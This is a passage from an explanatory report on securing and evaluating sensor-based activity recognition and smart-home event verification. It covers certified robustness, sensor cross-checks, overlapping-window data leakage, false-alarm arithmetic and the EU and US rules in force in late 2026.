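per number if the attacker spreads the change evenly. A change of 0.02 g to every number has a length of 0.39 g, about three times the radius, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Using more copies would not quite solve the problem. Even if 100,000 copies all received the same label, p would be at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius of 0.38 g would still be slightly too short. Adding more noise would extend the radius, but at p = 0.9 the noise would have to be about 0.31 g per reading, which could hide gentle movements. When Cohen and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 1.0 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44%.

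"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" used 100 model runs on noisy copies of each input to guess the most common label, and another 100,000 to calculate the radius within which changes to the input should not alter that label. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a graphics processor. A manufacturer can calculate radii in advance for test recordings, but they do not apply to a new window of sensor data recorded in somebody's home.

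Returning a label without a radius took about 100 runs of the network. On the small device in the University College London study, 100 runs would take about 0.1 seconds for the fastest network and 45 seconds for LeNet. LeNet would therefore be too slow for a watch that has a new window to classify every two seconds, and even the fastest network would use about 100 times as much energy on each classification as a single run does.

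The guarantee covers only whether the label changes, so a wrong label can be certified. If the woman with the injured knee limps and the model consistently labels her walking as "standing", that label can have a large certified radius. An attacker can also easily exceed the radius, since sound has produced false signals spanning up to 1 g in some accelerometers.

Researchers have adapted smoothing to other kinds of data. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes an asymmetric version whose guarantee extends further in some directions than in others, which could suit a window that mixes accelerometer and gyroscope readings. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) cites work by Doppa and colleagues that combines smoothing with statistical features of time series.

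### A guarantee for the average window

Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, developed a guarantee that needs only one noisy copy per prediction. It therefore adds almost no computation. The stream consists of blocks of readings, and the model uses the latest w blocks. If the attacker's changes have an average length of ε per block, then

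loss of accuracy ≤ w·erf(ε / (2√2·σ))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the attack grows. Each block appears in w windows, so altering one block can affect w predictions.

In the activity recognition tests, each block held 250 readings on six channels and the model used two blocks. With σ = 10 and ε = 1 in the units of the data, accuracy can drop by at most 8 percentage points. A model that used ten blocks could lose up to 40 points. Short windows therefore give a better guarantee, although they may cut off part of a person's fall.

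The guarantee applies to average accuracy over the whole stream, and Kumar and colleagues let the attacker save the attack budget for the most important moments. It is therefore a poor guarantee for fall detection, because falls are too rare to affect the average much. The method is better suited to measuring total daily walking time.

### Comparing sensors on a phone

If an attacker controls only part of a phone, the other sensors may reveal the attack. Sikder, Aksu and Uluagac (2017) tested *6thSense*, software that records once a second which of nine sensors are on or changing. When someone walks holding the phone, for instance, the accelerometer, gyroscope and light sensor readings all change. One version uses a Markov model to learn which patterns follow one another in ordinary use, and treats an unfamiliar transition as suspicious, such as the camera starting to record while the phone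 lies still at night.

The researchers collected data from 50 people and wrote malicious apps that responded to sensor signals, leaked recordings or secretly filmed the owner. The Markov version of the detector worked best when it required several suspicious seconds in a row before flagging a session. At that setting, it caught every malicious session and wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary ones, which would be about six false alarms a day if each session lasted five minutes. The paper describes 15 malicious test sessions, but its percentages are consistent with only ten. A detector that catches ten out of ten attacks in a test could still miss a quarter of attacks in the long run.

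Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because most of the data are harmless. One of the other classifiers was 99.78% accurate but missed 94% of malicious records. Sikder and colleagues also count harmless activity as the "positive" result, so their false positive rate is the share of attacks missed.

The software used about 4% of the phone's processing power and less than 40 MB of memory. The figures given for power rise with the length of the recording, as energy would, so they can't be used to estimate battery life. A follow-up, *A Context-aware Framework for Detecting Sensor-based Threats on Smart Devices* (Sikder, Aksu and Uluagac, 2019), added a smartwatch and expanded the study to 100 people, with accuracy above 96%.

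6thSense looks for apps that misuse sensors, not for false readings. Because it reduces motion data to "changing" or "not changing", it would probably miss malware that replaced one person's walking data with another's. The same simplification helps with harmless drift. A limp changes the size of the readings but not which sensors are active, so it should not cause a false alarm, although a new activity, such as using a wheelchair, might cause one.

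### Verifying events in the home

A smart home can check a reported event against its physical effects. Suppose the back door unlocks automatically when the front-door sensor reports that somebody has come home. An attacker who controls that sensor can unlock the back door with a false report. But when the front door really opens, it also changes the light and air pressure in the room and shakes nearby objects.

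Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Peeves*, used these traces to verify 22 types of event in an office shared by four people. They installed 48 sensors for two weeks and recorded 2,773 events. Their system works in four steps:

1. It learns which sensors respond to each event, and how long before or after the event they do so.
2. When a device reports an event, it collects the readings from those periods and subtracts the average from just before.
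3. It calculates five statistics for each sensor, such as the highest reading and the standard deviation.
4. A classifier decides whether the readings fit a real event.

A pressure sensor inside the fridge was one of the best at detecting that the office door had closed. The system achieved perfect results for nine types of event, but some other types left few reliable traces in the sensor data. The last column shows how many real events the system would reject if it were set to catch 99.9% of false reports made at random times.

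| Event | Equal error rate | Real events rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Door opened or closed | 0% | 0 of 356 |
| Light switched on | 0.02% | 0 of 25 |
| Window opened | 4.01% | 1 of 24 |
| Window closed | 15.24% | 8 of 24 |
| Doorbell used | 15.06% | 15 of 27 |
| Radiator switched off | 49.41% | 21 of 21 |

Households should therefore not use this system to verify that a radiator is off. It adds a strong check for the door, but it needs several extra sensors and takes a few seconds to collect their readings. The training and test data came from the same room in the same fortnight, so the study does not show how well the system copes with new furniture.

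Birnbach and colleagues also tested an attacker who can read every sensor and waits for a good moment to send a false report. With the system set to catch 99% of randomly timed false reports, this attacker succeeded 56% of the time for "fridge closed", after a typical wait of about eight minutes. For "door closed", the attacker succeeded 27% of the time, after a typical wait of 29 minutes. At the stricter setting that gave perfect results for the door, the attacker would have found no moment when a false report would succeed.

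An attacker can also time a false report to coincide with a real event that has a similar effect on a sensor. *Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification* gives the example of a television that brightens a room. If the attacker reports that the light has come on just as somebody switches on the television, the light sensor's reading fits the false report. Two real events can also mask each other's effects, as when an oven warms a room while the air conditioning cools it.

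In a studio flat and a patient's room, 67% of the physical patterns that Peeves had learned were vulnerable to such attacks. Adding patterns for combinations of events stopped 40% of the attacks, and moving two sensors in each room stopped the rest. This result applies to the appliances present at the time. A new television could create the same weakness, so the owner would need to repeat the analysis after buying one.

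### False sensors and dead sensors

Peeves assumes that the attacker cannot alter the sensors it uses for checking. *Haunted house* (2022) drops this assumption and finds that a single classifier is vulnerable to altered sensor data, while an approach that fuses the sensors' evidence is more secure. One likely reason is that a linear classifier adds up weighted readings, so one very large false value can outweigh many correct ones. Giving each sensor one vote limits the effect of a false value to that sensor's vote.

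The voting rule determines what an attacker who controls one sensor can do, and what happens when a sensor's battery runs out. For example, a system might use three sensors to detect falls and count a dead sensor as a vote for "no fall".

| Rule | One sensor falsely reports a fall | One sensor falsely reports no fall, or is dead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can raise the alarm | False alarm | The other two can still raise it |
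| Two must agree | No alarm | The other two must both detect the fall |
| All three must agree | No alarm | Every fall goes undetected |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree is a reasonable rule for detecting falls, but it fails once the attacker controls two of them. The sensors may also share a weakness. Three accelerometers of the same model may respond to the same sound, and an intruder who learns one password may get into all three devices that use it. A radar, a pressure mat and a watch are harder to fool at the same time than three sensors of the same kind.

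The hub should record a silent sensor as missing and alert somebody to check it. It can't immediately distinguish a flat battery from a jammed signal, but both call for a check. Physical checks can reveal faults as well as attacks. During their study, Birnbach and colleagues found a window blind that acknowledged commands without moving and a radiator valve that failed to detect that it was heating constantly.

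### Protecting the readings in transit

Signing the readings stops an intruder on the home network from editing data or replaying old readings, such as yesterday's from an empty room. The sensor holds a secret key and uses it to calculate a short code from each reading and a counter that never repeats. The hub rejects data with a wrong code or an old counter. A 32-byte code adds about 4% to a window of 384 two-byte numbers. The intruder can still block the messages, so the hub has to raise an alert when they stop. Signing also fails if an attacker extracts the key or alters the reading before the sensor signs it.

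App permissions limit which programs can use a sensor. Sikder and colleagues noted in 2017 that Android asked for permission to use the camera, microphone and GPS but not the motion sensors. Permissions take almost no computation, but they depend on the user refusing a malicious app. They also don't protect an employer from an employee who installs an app to fake attendance.

Encrypting Wi-Fi beamforming feedback would keep an eavesdropper from reading it, but an attacker could still use their own equipment to measure the room from the radio waves.

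Hardware attestation can reveal altered software on the hub. When the hub starts, a protected chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it, and the monitoring centre compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version. This check does not detect malware that enters through a flaw after the hub has started. If a model learns at home, each update changes its file and therefore its fingerprint. The manufacturer can attest the learning program and keep an approved model to restore, but it cannot approve in advance everything the model will learn.

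None of these measures protects against a false physical scene. If a cradle swings a phone, the phone can still sign the readings correctly, pass them to a permitted app and process them with approved software. The same is true of a radar's readings when a metasurface copies the reflections of a walking person, or when the radar faces the wall. A radar can at least store the reflections of the fixed furniture and raise an alert if they all change at once. Redecorating the room would also trigger this alert, so a person would have to check.

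### Acting safely when in doubt

A model can abstain when the evidence is weak. The smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12% of photographs when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force abstentions by finding a change that splits the copies almost evenly between two labels. If the fall detector treats an abstention as "no fall", this attack hides a fall without producing a wrong label.

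The detector could ask the man whether he is all right. If it abstains 12% of the time, asking after every abstention would mean over 5,000 questions a day. Asking only after five in a row would delay the question by ten seconds, but would reduce the number to about one a day if abstentions were independent. They would probably come in clusters, so he would be asked more often. If he does not answer, the system should call for help, because he may be unconscious. A call from somebody who knows his voice is a better check than a button, which a carer could press for him.

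The system can also fall back on a different sensor, such as a watch when the radar stops working. But an attacker may jam the better sensor to force the system to use the weaker one. A door that normally opens for phones inside a geofence should therefore fall back on a key or a badge, not on a less accurate position estimate.

Delay works well when waiting does little harm. An oven that has learned to turn on as its owner leaves for work could first send a message and stay off until the owner replies. The back door could stay locked until other sensors confirm that the front door has opened. But a smoke alarm that unlocks an exit should act immediately, since a false alarm is less dangerous than a locked door in a fire. The designer has to decide which error is worse for each action and make the safer choice the default.

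### Defences for each attacker

| Attacker | Defences to try first | Main costs | What can still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with a radio or loudspeaker | Adversarial training; a second type of sensor | Longer training, some accuracy, another device | Jamming, or a false scene that deceives both sensors |
| Malicious app | Permissions; checks on sensor use | About 4% of processing power, false alarms | An app that the user trusts and that follows normal patterns |
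| Intruder on the home network | Signed readings with a counter; alerts for missing data | Slightly more data, careful storage of keys | Blocking messages until somebody responds |
| Intruder in one smart device | Verification by other sensors | Extra sensors, a short delay, rejected real events | A false report timed to match a similar real event |
| Intruder in the hub | Attestation; an alarm button that bypasses the hub | Approving each update, another device | A flaw that the intruder exploits after start-up |
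| Carer alone with the equipment | Tamper alerts; a direct call to the resident | Staff time, alerts after redecorating | Interfering with every sensor, or answering for the resident |
| User faking their own data | Evidence from a device the user does not control | Privacy, and disputes with honest users | Help from whoever controls the other device |
| Dishonest contributor | Training-data filters; an approved model to restore | Slower adaptation to real changes | Poisoning in small steps |

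## Judging whether the evidence supports deployment

Suppose a city council wants to put the radar fall detector in 500 flats. The manufacturer reports 97% accuracy and an attack success rate of 5%. Neither figure means much until the council's assessor knows who took part in the tests, which attacks the testers tried and how the detector did for the people it served worst. The assessor can ask for the evidence in this order:

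1. A written threat model that names each attacker, their access and the harm they could do.
2. Accuracy on people, homes and devices absent from the training data, and on data from later months.
3. Attacks by testers who know how the defences work.
4. A physical trial of the finished product, since attacks on stored data can overstate or understate the danger from a real transmitter or reflector.
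5. Results for the worst activity and the worst-served person, alongside the average.
6. The same tests again after each update.

Failing an early test on the list can save the cost of the later ones. If the detector misses a third of falls in new homes even when no one is attacking it, the council does not need to pay for a jamming trial.

### Nearly identical windows in training and test data

Accuracy figures are often too high because of how researchers split their data. They cut each recording into overlapping windows, shuffle them, and put perhaps 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. Two consecutive windows share this fraction of their readings:

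(L − s) / L

where L is the length of a window and s is the time between the start of one window and the next. A five-second window that slides by 0.2 seconds shares 96% of its data with the one before.

An overlap of 50% is enough to cause the problem. Each window then shares its first half with the previous window and its second half with the next. In a random 80:20 split, a test window has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of these neighbours in the training set. There is a 64% chance (0.8²) that both are in the training set, in which case the model has trained on every reading in the test window.

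Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019), in *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, separated the effect of overlapping windows from the benefit of testing on people already in the training data. They used recordings of 17 people doing 33 fitness activities. Compared with tests on new people, random splitting inflated the scores of the two best classifiers by about 10% without overlap and by 16% with it. Overlapping windows did not improve scores on new people.

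*Too Good To Be True* (Tello, Degeler and Lazovik, 2023) lists 18 activity recognition papers that combined sliding windows with random splits. It also reports its own comparison, measured by F1 score.

| Data | Random split | Separate days or people |
|---|---|---|
| Motion and door sensors in one home, split by day | 95.2% | 56.6% |
| PAMAP2, body-worn sensors, split by person | 92.0% | 85.7% |
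| MHEALTH, body-worn sensors, split by person | 98.0% | 85.8% |

The first row shows that the problem goes beyond new people, since both tests used the same home. The other two rows are less precise because each separated test set contained only two people.

Scaling can also leak test data into training if software calculates each channel's average and spread from the whole dataset. A paper on Wi-Fi biometrics, also titled *SoK*, compares the accuracy under this method with the accuracy when scaling uses the training data alone, and rejects any set-up where the two differ by more than one percentage point.

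Random splitting can make a model look harder to attack, too. Imagine a classifier that gives each window the label of the nearest training window, with all the windows on a line. A test window of walking lies 0.1 from its overlapping neighbour in the training set, and 1.0 in the other direction from a window of standing. To change the label, an attacker has to move it by

(1.0 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.45

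If the walker is new and the nearest training window of walking is 0.8 away, moving the input by 0.1 is enough for the attack to succeed. An attack with a perturbation budget of 0.2 therefore succeeds in the second test, where the walker is new, although it fails in the first.

Adversarial training can give the same false impression, because the model may train on attacked copies of windows that nearly match the test windows. Dehghani's and Tello's teams measured accuracy without attacks, so the size of these effects is unknown. An assessor should ask for attack results on separated data as well as accuracy.

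### New people, devices and years

*FuseFi* (2025) presents a Wi-Fi activity recogniser that was 96.9% accurate when the same people appeared in training and testing, but 41.6% accurate on new people. Retraining only the last layer on five labelled four-second windows per activity from the new person, about two minutes of data in total, raised accuracy to 91.3%. This method needs little data, but one false label among five is 20% of the examples for that activity. If a product calibrates itself this way, testers should attack the calibration as well.

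*HARENA* (Burzer, King and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 neural network designs and three older methods on 29 wearable datasets. With three-second windows, scores were a median of 15.0 points lower for new people than for people in the training data, a drop about three times the typical spread between designs. The drop was 3.9 points on UCI, a dataset Sah and Ghasemzadeh used in their transfer attacks, and 50.5 points on a set of phone recordings from 51 people. Datasets with more people did not have smaller drops. The smallest drops came from laboratory recordings with scripted activities and a fixed sensor position, so a manufacturer learns more from varied homes and habits than from extra volunteers in the same laboratory.

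HARENA tests recognition, speed, memory and energy but not attacks, so a high place on its leaderboard is not evidence of security. Burzer and colleagues also did not test the effect of moving a sensor to a different part of the body.

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, changed the phone, the person and finally the year. They worked in a former silver mine in Germany, where ore distorts the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently in each place. A neural network used phone recordings of the field to identify the stretch of tunnel, usually about 25 m long, and the walking direction. They trained 112 configurations under each of three splits. Precision here is the share of windows assigned to a location that really came from it, averaged over all locations.

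| Test data | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Random split | 0.992 |
| New phone | 0.797 |
| New person and new phone | 0.532 |

After the researchers excluded 16 configurations that had failed every test, a high score on the random split did not predict a high score on new phones or people. A manufacturer that chooses a model by its random-split score could therefore choose one that works poorly for its customers.

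Platte and colleagues tested their models on recordings made 34 months after the training recordings, using a new person and a phone that had not been on sale when the training recordings were made. In 95% of 299 training runs, precision was above 0.39, compared with 0.024 for guessing. The test cannot separate the effect of time from that of the new phone and person. A manufacturer without years of its own data can start with public recordings, such as the 25 months of Wi-Fi fingerprints used to test repairs to indoor positioning.

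### A watch on the other wrist

People also wear the same device in different ways. In the exercise data behind *Robust In-the-Wild Exercise Recognition from a Single Wearable*, two participants wore their devices on the wrong wrists and two wore one upside down. The sensor then records the same movements along different axes, and the model keeps producing labels without warning.

*REFIT* (Tang, 2026) trained models on data from sensors worn on one side of the body, then tested them on new people wearing the sensors on the other side. Accuracy averaged 44.2% over five datasets. The REFIT software raised it to 70.5% without labels or retraining. The software tries all 48 ways of reordering and reversing a sensor's three axes and keeps the one that best matches the training data. It compares average acceleration, which is mostly gravity, and how the axes vary together. For sensors that people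 had taken off and put back on, a version limited to rotations raised accuracy from 54.7% to 95.5%. When a sensor had moved to another part of the body, correction hardly helped, and accuracy stayed below 28%.

REFIT can also estimate from the model's confidence whether the correction has worked, and prompt the wearer to put the sensor back if it has not. One rule kept 85.2% of the successful corrections and rejected 95.2% of the failed ones. However, REFIT needs data from several activities, so a person who puts on a watch and sits down to read may wait a long time for a good correction. In one dataset, 21 minutes of continuous recording gave 50.1% accuracy, while the same amount of data sampled across the whole recording gave 85.1%.

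Tang did not test REFIT against an attacker. Sound that produces a steady false acceleration could change the apparent direction of gravity and make the software turn the axes the wrong way. An assessor should ask for a test against this attack before accepting REFIT as a safeguard.

### Attacks on the finished product

Testers who know the defence should adapt the attack to it. If the product raises an alarm after three suspicious windows in a row, they can disturb two windows and then pause. If it abstains when its confidence is low, they can try to make it abstain during a fall. If it uses a drift detector, they can time their changes to the detector's window lengths.

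An assessor can spot some weak attacks from the results alone. The defender should never do better when the attacker has either a larger budget or fewer restrictions. The results for SecureSense, the University College London benchmark and ADV-NILM each violated one of these two rules.

A physical trial needs many attempts to show that an attack rarely succeeds. If 20 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be 14%, since an attack with that rate fails 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a 5% success rate with the same confidence takes 59 failed attacks in a row. Fifty-nine attempts in one room on one afternoon are weaker evidence than 59 independent ones, because they share the same furniture, temperature and sensor.

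The trial should use the model that customers will receive. Burzer and colleagues measured accuracy on full-precision models but measured speed and memory use on a microcontroller running neural networks compressed to 8-bit numbers. Their results therefore do not show how accurate the compressed networks are.

The hardware also limits the choice of defence. On a Samsung watch, HARENA's most accurate design took an average of 131 milliseconds to classify a three-second window, and a much smaller design, LITEWAY-Light, took 12.8 milliseconds. Randomised smoothing with 100 noisy copies, run one after another, would raise these times to 13.1 seconds and 1.28 seconds. A new window arrives every 1.5 seconds, so of the two, only LITEWAY-Light could keep up. It scored only 1.9 points lower, so it may be the better choice if the manufacturer wants to use smoothing. On the microcontroller, only nine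 of the 19 methods could keep up, even without a defence.

### Averages that hide failures

An average can hide a detector's complete failure for one person. If it works perfectly for 19 people and never for the twentieth, its average is still 95%. Averages over activities hide failures in the same way. In the home that Tello and colleagues studied, the model recognised when someone took morning and evening medicine with over 72% accuracy on the random split, but under 23% when the data were split by day. The overall score would be of little use to a relative who relied on the model for medication reminders.

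The outcome can also vary between trainings of the same model, because training is partly random. Platte and colleagues found a configuration whose average over repeated trainings easily passed their test, while its worst 5% of trainings scored less than a tenth of what guessing would. They propose approving a model only if 95% of its trainings score at least several times what guessing would. This matters when a manufacturer retrains a product regularly. If one training in ten fails and the manufacturer sends out four updates a year without checking them, there is a 34% chance of at least one bad update each year.

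An assessor should also ask for the raw predictions. Platte and colleagues found that two of their own archived analysis files had multiplied some scores by 0.8 or 0.7, with no reason given. They could correct the later results with confidence because they had kept the tables of true and predicted locations.

### False alarms in one home

A detector that makes one decision per 2.56-second window makes 33,750 decisions a day. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary windows, it raises about 34 false alarms a day in one home. Overlapping the windows by half would double both the decisions and the false alarms.

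Requiring several flags in a row reduces the alarms. If c is the chance that another wrong flag follows a wrong flag, and the alarm sounds once when a streak reaches n flags, then

false alarms per day = 33,750 × 0.001 × (1 − c) × cⁿ⁻¹

For independent errors, c is 0.001. The table compares this with errors that occur together.

| Flags required | Independent errors | c = 50% | c = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
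| 1 | 34 a day | 17 a day | 3.4 a day |
| 2 | 1 a month | 8.4 a day | 3.0 a day |
| 3 | 1 in 81 years | 4.2 a day | 2.7 a day |

Every column has the same 34 wrong flags a day. When these flags come in clusters, the detector raises fewer separate alarms to begin with, but requiring a longer streak removes few of them. Clusters are likely in a home because a moved chair stays moved and vacuuming lasts several minutes. Overlapping windows make clusters even more likely, since one odd reading affects two decisions.

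Waiting for three flags also delays the alarm until at least 7.7 seconds after the attack starts. If its misses were independent, a detector that catches 90% of attacked windows would flag three given consecutive windows only 73% of the time.

The assessor should ask for false alarms per day in continuous recordings from real homes, because shuffled windows hide clusters of false alarms. If 90 days of recording produce no false alarms, the true rate is probably below one a month. Three days in each of 30 homes would be better evidence than 90 days in one. Even one false alarm a month per flat would mean about 17 calls a day from the council's 500 flats.

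### Legal duties in December 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lives. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. Providers of systems that keep learning must also deal with biased outputs that feed back into later training.

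These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the trade association Leaseurope, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. A system that evaluates employees' behaviour belongs to the first group. A fall detector belongs to the second if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. An ordinary step counter or home motion alert usually belongs to neither.

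The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products, including fitness watches, routers and home alarms, but not products covered by the EU's medical device regulations. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products securely, test their security regularly and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Separate EU rules for radio equipment have required many internet-connected products to protect networks and personal data since August 2025.

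In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company seeking the regulator's permission to sell such a device must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the software's components. It must also have processes for keeping the device secure and issuing updates.

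| Rules | Status | Usually outside |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Step counters, home motion alerts, household energy apps |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting applies now, the main duties from December 2027 | Medical devices under EU device law |
| US section 524B | Applies now | General wellness apps, home motion alerts |

Whether a feature counts as a medical device can depend more on the manufacturer's stated purpose than on the sensor. US law excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with diagnosing or treating disease. A watch's step counter can therefore be exempt from the medical device rules even if they cover a heart-rhythm feature on the same watch. None of the three laws sets a maximum attack success rate or false-alarm rate, so the council would have to put its own limits in the purchase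 contract.
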